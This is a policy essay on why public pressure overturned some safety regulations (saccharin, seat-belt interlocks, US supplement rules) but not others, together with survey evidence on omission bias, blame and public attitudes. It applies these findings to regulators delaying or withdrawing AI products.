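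The law classifies plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by how they were made. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and they are exempt from most GM rules. All other plants fall into category 2 and still need approval and a label. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, so the traits that Brazilian and Indian farmers broke the law to get remain under the stricter rules. Governments can still ban farmers from growing category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use either kind (ISAAA, *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*). Critics think the safeguards are weak. Inf'OGM (2026), a French group that monitors GM crops, calls the law a deregulation of the vast majority of the "new GMOs".

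Consumers do not seem to have asked for any of this. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) lists products that are available or well advanced outside the EU. Some shoppers would notice low-gluten wheat, but they would not notice other products on the list, such as disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize. There is better evidence that farmers did ask. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quotes a statement that they had "long been calling for access" to these tools, and reports that Copa and Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, welcomed the vote. However, statements made by the winning side after a vote are poor evidence of who caused the result. Farm organisations were also divided, since organic growers feared contamination and others feared that seed companies would patent ordinary traits.

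Scientists began the campaign within months of the 2018 ruling, when researchers at dozens of European institutes called for a change. Nobel laureates later wrote to Parliament in support. Seed companies added the argument about competition, which became stronger as the United States, Argentina, Japan and then England exempted many edited plants from their GM rules. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) lists a competitive farm and food sector among the law's aims. The old rule was also hard to enforce on imports, because inspectors often cannot tell an edited plant from one with a natural mutation. Most likely, scientists and seed companies pushed for the change, exemptions in rival countries were their best argument, and the public had become indifferent enough for politicians to agree.

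### Who has to see the benefit

| Product | Who stood to gain | What they could do themselves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food in the EU | Seed companies and some farmers; little for shoppers | Shoppers had no reason to act | Restrictions lasted |
| GM animal feed in the EU | Livestock farmers | Lobby through established unions | Imports continued |
| Weedkiller-tolerant soy in Brazil | Soy growers | Smuggle, save and share seed | Legal in stages, 2003–2005 |
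| Insect-resistant cotton in India | Cotton growers | Keep the crop and buy more seed | Approved in 2002 |
| Golden Rice in the Philippines | Children short of vitamin A | Almost nothing | Approved in 2021, revoked in 2024 |
| Gene-edited crops in the EU | Breeders, seed companies, some farmers | Lobby, or move research abroad | Law relaxed in 2026 |

The size of a benefit explains these outcomes poorly. Golden Rice offered the most to each person who needed it but had the least political force. Soy and cotton growers gained some money each season, but they could compare their fields with a neighbour's, they knew whom to blame for the ban, and they could get the seed without anyone's permission. Once they had planted it, governments had to choose between legalising the crop and destroying it in front of its owners. In the EU, organised groups won on gene editing without a popular revolt or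 mass disobedience, though it took them eight years.

Most users of a withheld AI assistant are more like Brazilian soy growers than European shoppers. They know what they are missing, and some can still reach the service through a VPN, which hides their location. Other AI products mainly benefit people who will never use them. A system that reads hospital scans, for example, helps patients who don't know it exists. If a regulator wrongly refused both the assistant and the scan reader, public pressure would probably get the assistant approved first, even if the scan reader would have saved more lives.

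## Safety rules overturned by consumers, and regulators that kept support

Brazilian soy growers defeated a ban by planting anyway and waiting for the government to give in. American consumers have more often fought safety rules by writing to Congress. Three times between 1974 and 1994, their letters helped persuade legislators to overrule a safety agency and take away some of its powers. Other regulators have withdrawn popular products or limited contested research without provoking a similar backlash.

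### Saccharin and the missing substitute

A 1958 American law forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however useful it is. *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (Cummings, 1984), a doctoral thesis funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris, compares public reactions when the government applied this standard to two sweeteners. After the government banned cyclamate in 1969 because of bladder tumours in rats, 87% of people in a survey said they were grateful for the protection. In March 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin for the same reason, but only 16% were grateful, and 69% thought the danger was exaggerated.

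Cummings's main explanation is that people who lost cyclamate could switch to saccharin, but losing saccharin would leave people with no artificial sweetener. The Vietnam War and Watergate had also damaged trust in government between the two surveys, so the missing substitute may not explain the whole difference.

The evidence from rats was good. Three independent experiments had found more bladder cancer in rats that ate large amounts of saccharin, according to *Cancer Testing Technology and Saccharin* (1977), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. Sherwin Gardner, the FDA's acting head, tried to prevent a panic by explaining that a person would have to drink 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose, but the number made the saccharin ban look absurd.

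But researchers use such high doses to detect risks that a small study would otherwise miss. If saccharin gave cancer to one American in 10,000, about 22,000 people would fall ill, yet a test on a few hundred rats at ordinary doses would almost certainly not show the effect. Estimating the risk to people from the rat results was much harder. *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* (Park, 1977) reported an FDA estimate of about 1,200 bladder cancers a year, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought that no reliable estimate was possible.

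Shoppers cleared the shelves of diet products within two weeks. Time reported that two of every three letters and calls to some congressional offices were about saccharin. One congressman proposed a label warning that saccharin was dangerous to "your rats' health". The Calorie Control Council, a trade association for diet foods, hired a public relations firm and spent close to $1 million in less than a month, much of it on advertisements urging readers to write to Congress. Two diabetes charities joined in, which made a soft drink ingredient seem like a medicine, although nobody had tested whether sweeteners improved health.

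In April the FDA offered to let shops sell saccharin as tablets or powder, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*. People could have sweetened their own coffee but not bought diet soda. Cummings accuses the Calorie Control Council of ignoring this option and calling the proposal a total ban. The advertisement she reprints does mention the option, with a warning not to count on it. The warning was fair, because the FDA would have allowed the tablets only if someone proved they had a health benefit. Canada, which acted against saccharin at the same time, removed it from soft drinks but let pharmacies keep selling it. Cyclamate was still legal there, and the restrictions on saccharin in food lasted until 2014.

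Congress took just over eight months to overrule the FDA's proposal to restrict saccharin. The *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) barred the agency for 18 months from restricting saccharin based on studies it already had, and required a warning label in the meantime. The bar applied only to saccharin, and the FDA could still have acted on new evidence. But Congress kept renewing the bar, and the FDA dropped its proposal in 1991. Despite the label, Americans used more saccharin per head in 1982 than in 1977, according to Cummings's figures.

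Scientists went on disagreeing for another two decades. In 1997 the US National Institutes of Health announced that government advisers had voted four to three to keep saccharin on the official list of suspected carcinogens. The government removed it in 2000 because research showed that saccharin causes tumours in rats through a process that does not occur in people. The director of the institute that keeps the list still called the earlier caution prudent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*.

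The protesters of 1977 were right about saccharin, although they could not have known why. They had also been wrong to be grateful for the cyclamate ban in 1969. The National Cancer Institute's *Artificial Sweeteners and Cancer* reports that scientists have since concluded that cyclamate does not cause cancer either, and that it remains banned in the United States. Both decisions look in hindsight like wrongful refusals, but public pressure corrected only the saccharin decision, which would have left people without a sweetener.

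### The car that would not start

Seat belts reduce the risk of death in a crash by about 45% for people in the front seats of cars, according to the US National Academies. In the early 1970s, only about one American in seven wore one. From August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars without airbags or other automatic protection to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until everyone in front had buckled up. Few cars had airbags, so nearly all new cars had an interlock. NHTSA saw it as a stopgap until automatic protection was ready.

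The seat belt interlock raised belt use at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports a count at 138 roadside sites in which 59% of drivers wore belts in 1974 cars with interlocks, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with only a buzzer and a light. A second count, in 19 cities, found 67% compared with 28%. But the effect faded as drivers learned to disconnect the device. NHTSA could have foreseen this from the one trial it had funded, in which a third of people driving rental cars said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. The trial also found no significant difference between the interlock and a buzzer.

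Drivers needed little organising to oppose the seat-belt interlock, because they encountered it every time they tried to start the car. The belts were uncomfortable, and a bag of groceries on a seat could register as a passenger. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar who co-wrote a history of American car safety, says that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", in which President Nixon had the prosecutor investigating him dismissed.

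In October 1974, little more than a year after the rule took effect, Congress forbade NHTSA to require interlocks or any buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. The same law let Congress veto any future airbag rule within 60 days, according to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought*. The short buzzer that NHTSA could still require made little difference in a test at Phoenix airport, where 13.1% of rental drivers with the buzzer wore belts, compared with 12.8% of those without it. Congress did not lift the limit on buzzers until 2012.

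Later evidence strongly supported NHTSA's view of seat belts, though not its choice of device. In 2002 the agency estimated that each percentage-point increase in belt use saved about 250 lives a year. The interlock had raised use by more than 30 points in cars fitted with it, so it would probably have saved a substantial number of lives if Congress had kept it, even allowing for drivers who would have cut the wires.

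Ten years later, Americans began to accept a stricter rule. In 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but offered to cancel the order if states with two-thirds of the population made people wear belts. The carmakers then lobbied hard for belt laws. The states did not reach the threshold in time, but nearly all eventually passed a law, and belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in the early 2000s. Many of the laws let the police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else.

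Even so, voters took time to accept belt laws. Massachusetts voters repealed their state's law in 1986 and upheld a new one in 1994. They still had no substitute for driving unbelted, but by then many more of them were used to wearing a belt. Interlocks have stayed unpopular. In research by an insurers' institute, more than 80% of participants favoured stronger reminders but only 32% favoured an ignition interlock, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

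### A campaign for vitamins

In 1989, L-tryptophan, an amino acid that people took for insomnia, was linked to about 1,500 cases of a painful muscle and blood disorder, 38 of them fatal. The FDA had it taken off the market, and there was no lasting consumer revolt. Investigators traced the outbreak to a single Japanese manufacturer, so the outbreak was better evidence for factory checks than for treating amino acids as drugs. The FDA also had evidence that a few other supplements could damage the liver or kidneys, but it thought most ingredients were fairly safe.

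In mid-1993 the Food and Drug Administration announced it was considering regulating some amino acids and herbs as drugs or food additives. It was also about to enforce a 1990 law that required significant agreement among scientists for health claims on labels. The Los Angeles Times' *The Potent Politics of Vitamins* (1994) describes what followed. Manufacturers told customers that they might soon need a prescription for vitamins, or lose them altogether. In a television advertisement, armed police broke into the actor Mel Gibson's house to seize his vitamins. Some health food stores gave discounts to customers who wrote to Congress, and others let customers call Congress for free. Senator Barbara Boxer of California received 35,000 letters on the subject in a year, twice as many as on education.

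The FDA replied that it did not plan to carry out any of the options it had listed, and that people could keep buying safe products. This does not seem to have reassured many of the 100 million Americans who took supplements. According to Natural Products Insider's *DSHEA*, an industry account, only the Vietnam War has brought Congress more letters. People have made similar claims about the saccharin and interlock letters, so the ranking is doubtful, but all three campaigns were clearly very large.

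Congress passed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 about 16 months after the FDA's announcement. Until then, the agency could treat supplement ingredients as food additives, whose makers must prove that they are safe. The law abolished this precautionary rule for supplements and made the agency prove that a supplement was dangerous instead. Congress had done the same on a smaller scale in 1976, when it limited the FDA's control over what supplements contained.

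The downside became clearer with ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss. The FDA proposed limits in 1997 after reports of strokes and heart attacks, but did not ban it until 2004, a year after the death of a professional baseball player who had taken it. Tommy Thompson, then the health secretary, thought Congress should revisit the subject (quoted in McCann, *Dietary Supplement Labeling*, 2021). Andrew Geller and colleagues estimated in 2015 that supplements send about 23,000 Americans to emergency rooms each year. That is a small share of users, and the estimate does not measure any benefits.

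The campaigners also had some real grievances. When Congress told the FDA to consider four health claims, the agency at first approved only one, about calcium and bone loss. It later accepted that folic acid, taken in pregnancy, prevents serious birth defects, so its standard had for a time kept useful information off labels. *FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Consumer* (Grossman, 2019) treats such changes as part of a longer shift since the 1960s, in which American law came to see consumers as able to decide for themselves and the FDA lost some of its role as gatekeeper. On that account, the letters sped up a change already under way.

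### Fourteen days

Britain's regulation of embryo research began with a public inquiry. After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead a committee on what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended letting scientists study human embryos under licence for up to 14 days, about when the first sign of the body's layout appears, a line called the primitive streak. Warnock defended the use of a number as practical, saying "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

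The argument continued after the report. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and families with inherited diseases then campaigned for several years, and shortly before the decisive vote in 1990, a London team announced pregnancies from embryos it had screened for such diseases. The Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research. Demand for a future benefit helped change the result, but the campaigners also accepted a strict limit on the research.

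The 1990 law created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses clinics and research projects. It has since approved work that many people find disturbing. In 2008 it licensed two teams to put human genetic material into animal eggs, and in 2017 it gave a clinic the first licence for a treatment that combines DNA from three people. Parliament had voted for that treatment two years earlier, so the HFEA did not have to settle the ethical question alone. In 2010 the government planned to abolish the authority to reduce the number of public bodies, not because of public anger, but ministers dropped the plan.

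The settlement has critics. The Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose* notes that the main official reason for regulation was the embryo's special status, and protecting patients came second. Warnock herself came to agree with critics that it was hypocritical to claim to respect something one was going to destroy.

The 14-day limit also lasted because it barely restricted scientists for about 25 years, when nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Two teams came close in 2016, and pressure to extend the limit has grown since. The HFEA itself now recommends a longer limit, because studying older embryos could provide valuable information. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics credits the 1984 report with much of the law's long life, but says that scientific advances are increasingly testing the law's boundaries.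 The 14-day rule therefore shows that a clear limit can let contested work go ahead, but it provides little evidence that such a limit survives once people want what it forbids.

### Pausing a vaccine

In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries stopped giving AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of rare and sometimes fatal blood clots. On 18 March the EU's medicines agency said the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed, many of them only for older people. On 13 April American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine because of similar clots in six women, and lifted the pause after ten days. In both cases the authorities gave up some protection against a disease that was killing thousands of people a day.

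Many experts expected lasting damage to public confidence. The BMJ's *Restoring confidence after the covid-19 Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine pause* (2021) predicted that confidence would be hard to restore. It cited research on earlier suspensions, including one in Australia in 2010, after which flu vaccination of young children in Western Australia stayed low for years. Later studies had conflicting results, partly because they measured different things.

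| Where | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Spain, Italy | Belief that AstraZeneca's vaccine was safe | Fell sharply |
| EU | Hesitancy about Covid-19 vaccines in general | Rose after the suspensions |
| Luxembourg and nearby regions | Intention to get vaccinated, before and after 18 March | Rose at once when the EU agency backed the vaccine and countries resumed |
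| United Kingdom, which did not pause | Intention to get vaccinated | No change |
| United States | Belief that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was safe | Fell from 52% to 37% |
| United States | Willingness of undecided people to take Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | Fell from 33% to 17% |
| United States | Hesitancy about Covid-19 vaccines in general | No increase |

The first result comes from YouGov's *Perceived safety drops substantially in France, Germany, Spain and Italy*. The EU-wide result comes from Bloomberg's *Vaccine Hesitancy Rose in EU After Pause in AstraZeneca Shots* (2021), and the British result comes from the University of Stirling's *AstraZeneca suspension did not impact vaccine intentions*. For the United States, Hogberg's *Public confidence in Johnson & Johnson vaccine plummets after FDA pause* (2021) reported the fall in perceived safety, and SurveyMonkey's *Poll* reported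 the fall in willingness.

The clearest American evidence on general vaccine hesitancy is the COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use*, which surveyed some of the same people before and after the pause. Almost all respondents had heard of the pause, but hesitancy fell slightly, largely because a fair number of hesitant people had been vaccinated in the meantime. In *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm*, Jacobson (2021) reviewed the polls a month after the pause began and called the evidence mixed.

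Most of these results are compatible. People lost confidence in the paused vaccine, which was a reasonable response to a real danger. Later research confirmed the link to clots, and American regulators restricted Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in 2022. Whether the doubt spread to other vaccines seems to have depended on the country. Americans could easily switch, because Johnson & Johnson had supplied only a small share of their doses, whereas European governments were short of vaccine and had counted on AstraZeneca. Europeans also heard different advice from neighbouring countries. But a pause does not always make people hesitant. Denmark was among the first countries to stop using AstraZeneca's vaccine and later dropped it. Yet fewer than 10% of Danes were hesitant in the February and March survey that Bloomberg describes, compared with 61% of Bulgarians.

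None of these surveys included a direct question about whether people still accepted the regulators' right to decide. The best evidence on this point is that no legislature responded by taking away a medicines agency's power to suspend a vaccine.

### Comparing the cases

The table scores each case on five features that might affect whether a rule survives.

| Case | Already in use | Substitutes | Harm easy to picture | Traceable to one body | Intermediate option | Outcome |
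|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclamate, US, 1969 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No lasting one | Ban held |
| Seat-belt interlock, US, 1973–74 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not for drivers | Overruled |
| Saccharin, US, 1977 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Uncertain | Overruled |
| Saccharin, Canada, 1977 | Yes | Some | No | Yes | Yes | Restrictions held |
| State seat-belt laws, US, from 1984 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Often | Mostly held |
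| L-tryptophan, US, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Withdrawal held |
| Supplements, US, 1993–94 | Yes | Yes, but many users feared losing everything | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Overruled |
| Ephedra, US, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ban held |
| Embryo research, UK, from 1990 | No | Some | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Limit held |
| AstraZeneca vaccine, Europe, 2021 | Yes | Scarce | Yes | No | Yes | Powers kept |
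| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, US, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Powers kept |

No single feature separates the rules that fell from those that lasted. Congress overruled agencies only over products people already used and decisions they could trace to the agency, but the bans on cyclamate and ephedra had both features and held. Congress overturned the seat-belt interlock even though everyone can picture a car crash. The FDA lost on supplements after offering users nearly everything they wanted.

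Whether people believed they would have a substitute comes closest to explaining the outcomes. Saccharin users faced losing the only artificial sweetener on sale, car buyers could hardly find a new car without an interlock, and supplement users thought the FDA wanted to take all supplements off the market. State seat-belt laws don't fit this pattern, because they left drivers no legal alternative and mostly survived. Carmakers supported those laws, whereas none of the overruled agencies had the support of the industry it was regulating.

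A pattern found this way is a guess to test on other cases. Eleven cases are far too few for five features, which can combine in 32 ways even if each is only a yes or no. Several of the scores are also judgements made with the outcome already known. The cases are all famous, and historians rarely write about bans that nobody fought. All three overrulings happened in the United States, where legislators can defy their party leaders more easily than in Britain, so the letters might have had less effect elsewhere.

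The table also leaves out who bears the risk. Dieters, drivers and supplement users were mostly endangering themselves, so the rules were easy to present as an insult to free adults. That complaint is weaker when an AI model mainly endangers people other than its users.

If substitutes do matter, regulators should face less anger over an order against one company's AI assistant than over a rule for every assistant of the same kind, because users can switch to a rival. But the wider rule is fairer to the companies and, where all the products share a defect, safer for the public.

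## What surveys and experiments show about public wishes and blame

Researchers can isolate the effect of one detail by giving two groups of people the same story with only that detail changed and comparing their answers. They can't do this with past events, for example to learn whether having a second sweetener on sale would have mattered in 1977. Psychologists and political scientists have used this method to test whether people forgive harm from inaction and whether politicians can escape blame by handing a decision to someone else. Others have searched election results for signs that voters care about prevention. Polls about AI are far more common than experiments, but most cover AI in general, so they reveal little about how people would react to losing a particular product.

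### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. People gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted up to 9 in 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most people stopped well below that. The reluctant ones would tolerate about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all.

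Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. The experiment gives a rough value for w, the weight on forgone benefits relative to harms in the earlier worked example. Someone who will accept at most 5 deaths from a vaccine to prevent 10 from flu treats a prevented death as half as important as a caused one, so w is about one half. This is a much milder distortion than the one tenth used in the example, and the estimate applies only to the reluctant people. Parents deciding for their own child may also judge differently from citizens judging an official.

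Many people show no omission bias. Baron and Ritov describe an experiment about a tennis player whose opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one version the player recommends a salad dressing that contains it, and in the other he keeps quiet while the opponent chooses the dressing himself. Of 33 people, 23 saw no difference between the two, and the other ten thought the recommendation was worse. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question whether reluctance to vaccinate involves either an omission or a bias.

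*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77) between responses to harmful acts and responses to harmful omissions. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a harmful act would be harsher than one of a harmful omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions. It may be smaller than measured, because the paper found some signs of publication bias. Drug reviewers who expect more blame for a bad approval than for a bad delay are probably right, but the difference may be smaller than they fear.

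A general-purpose AI assistant needs no official's approval to launch, so the only action an official can take is to stop it. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction, therefore adds to the effect of traceability in favouring release.

Ritov and Baron found in 1992 that people, who usually prefer to leave things as they are, favoured change when it would happen without action and keeping things the same required action. This suggests that people might accept a withdrawal more easily if permission to sell an AI product expired unless the regulator renewed it. The effect would be limited, because a later study by Schweitzer found that people were attached to the status quo even when every option required action, and users of a popular assistant would notice its disappearance under any procedure.

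Omission bias also depends on who gets hurt. It shrank sharply when Ritov and Baron told people that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu. The bias should therefore be stronger when an AI model helps its users but harms strangers. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012), a reprint of the original paper, also reports that people became more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that only some children were at risk from the vaccine, even though the overall risk was the same and no available test could identify those children. AI regulators may face the same reaction if they know that a chatbot will harm some vulnerable users but can't tell which ones.

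### Do voters reward prevention?

A regulator who stops a dangerous product has the same problem as an official who pays for flood defences, because nobody sees the damage they prevented. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in about 3,000 US counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one presidential term and about $15 in the long run. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

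The study is observational. Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, but presidents do not hand out relief at random. Counties that had voted for the president's party received more of it. Healy and Malhotra also controlled for earlier votes, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Another of their results suggests a different interpretation. Relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, won votes, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore have been rewarding money they received themselves, without objecting to prevention. AI raises a similar problem for regulators, since each user benefits directly from an assistant, while everyone shares the protection from its misuse.

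Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Each respondent also rated four imaginary governors who had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief. Any governor who spent more had also raised taxes and cut other programmes. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

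People answering questions about imaginary governors have nothing at stake, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 measures on disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters since 1990. Voters passed nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters. The sample is small, though, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster.

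Voters may not hear about prevention. The researchers told survey respondents what each governor had done, and the ballot measure was put to voters directly, but in an ordinary presidential election few people know how much their county received for flood control. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. An AI regulator might make the same mistake and fail to publicise the harm it had prevented. But people who can't use an assistant because of a regulator's caution know exactly what they are missing, whereas the survey described the downsides of prevention only as higher taxes and unspecified cuts.

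### Handing over the decision

Christopher Hood describes making someone else formally responsible as one way to avoid blame. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) tested whether this protects politicians. They showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly damaged streets in an imaginary place called Normaltown. Each person then read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of who managed the repairs and rated how much local politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

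| Who managed the repairs | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| No information | 75.4 |
| The politicians themselves | 80.6 |
| A separate unit inside the local government | 76.4 |
| A private company | 77.9 |

Delegating to the internal unit reduced blame on politicians by about 4 points compared with having politicians manage directly. But politicians did about as well when people were not told who was in charge. Delegating to the company made no statistically significant difference. However, the results for the unit and the company were too close to tell apart, so the experiment does not establish that one protects politicians better than the other.

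*A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* had 3,600 participants and included Hong Kong and South Korea as well as the original Western setting. It found evidence that contracting out helps politicians avoid blame. Delegation therefore seems to help at least sometimes, but in the original experiment politicians still got most of the blame.

An independent AI agency might give legislators similarly modest protection. But the streets were an obvious failure by a public service, and people may react differently when an agency refuses a product whose dangers they have not seen.

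### Safety or innovation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment on AI rules that surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each country's sample had at least 2,000 people and matched its population by age, gender and education. In all seven countries, respondents agreed on average that AI needs regulation.

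The researchers then used a conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of options with randomly varied features and asks which option they prefer. This randomness lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice without asking people to explain their reasons. The proposals for regulating AI varied in three ways: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

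People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. In about 43% of the pairs, however, both proposals had the same aim. Those pairs pull the average towards 50%, so where the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. This is a clear preference, but people still chose innovation in about 40% of those cases. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

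The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), as chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, while left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ.

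Elites, defined as highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, also preferred safety, but less strongly than everyone else. This comparison was exploratory and needs confirmation, but if it holds, the people most likely to write or advise on AI rules care somewhat less about safety than the public does. Elites were keener than others to have governments rather than firms develop the rules.

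Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that rules emphasising safety are more likely to last politically, and that the American approach is out of line with what Americans want. The first conclusion has weaker support, because none of the proposals specified a product that respondents would lose or how long they would wait for it. The researchers described AI's benefits and risks before each set of choices, but the benefits were general, such as productivity and security. A respondent could choose safety every time and still complain if a regulator switched off the assistant they use at work.

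A similar experiment could come closer to an answer by varying the length of a delay. As an invented example, if each month of delay made people 2 percentage points less likely to choose a proposal, and halving the risk of stolen bank details made them 12 points more likely, they would accept about six months' delay for that reduction in risk. Real results would give regulators a usable estimate of how the public weighs forgone benefits against harms. Repeating the experiment with people who already use the product would show how much more they mind losing it than people without it mind waiting.

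### What the polls measure

Polls consistently find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% of adults said AI was developing too slowly. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly. YouGov (2026) found that majorities in every age group said "too quickly." Because the pollsters agree, the result is unlikely to come from one oddly worded question.

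Public attitudes toward AI are also fairly stable. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50% and 10%.

But people who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want a regulator to delay a particular product. They might be thinking of job losses, fake videos or weapons. Polls also let people support several goals without choosing between them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. So at least about three in ten rated both highly important.

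If relying on AI makes people oppose regulating it, heavy users should want fewer rules than non-users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a rough check, because it surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 and grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the US positively over ten years | 9% | 14% | 29% |
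| Expect AI to affect the US negatively | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Government has regulated AI too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has regulated AI too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day, were much more hopeful about it than non-users, but 63% of them thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The 8-point gap between them and non-users on this question could be due to chance in groups of this size. Heavy users were no more likely than non-users to say there was too much regulation.

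This is weak evidence against a simple version of platform power, in which anyone who relies on a service sides with its owner. People choose whether to use AI, so users and non-users may differ in other ways that affect their politics. The question also did not mention losing access, so frequent users may want stricter rules for AI companies while assuming that they will keep their own assistant.

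Public views of AI also differ by use. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. In the summer, only 6% expected a positive effect on personal privacy and data security, while 69% expected a negative one. A medical regulator that refuses an AI product may therefore meet more public resistance than a privacy authority that does the same, at least if people hear about the refusal.

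### What people would accept to go without AI

Economists can estimate how much people value something by asking how much money they would need to go without it for a while. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that American users of generative AI would need $98 on average to give it up for a month. Across 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year. If the estimate is roughly right, a rule that took these tools away from everyone would eliminate a large benefit that official economic statistics mostly leave out.

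Users would lose much less from a delay to a single feature, because they could switch to another tool. An average can also combine a few people who depend on AI with many who would hardly miss it. The $98 also leaves out any harm to people other than the user.

Answers to such questions also depend on their wording. Baron and Ritov note that people usually demand more money to give up a good than they would pay to get it. The same assistant can therefore seem more valuable when a regulator plans to remove it than when the regulator plans to block its release. This fits Weaver's claim that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, but it leaves the regulator with two different estimates of the same benefit.

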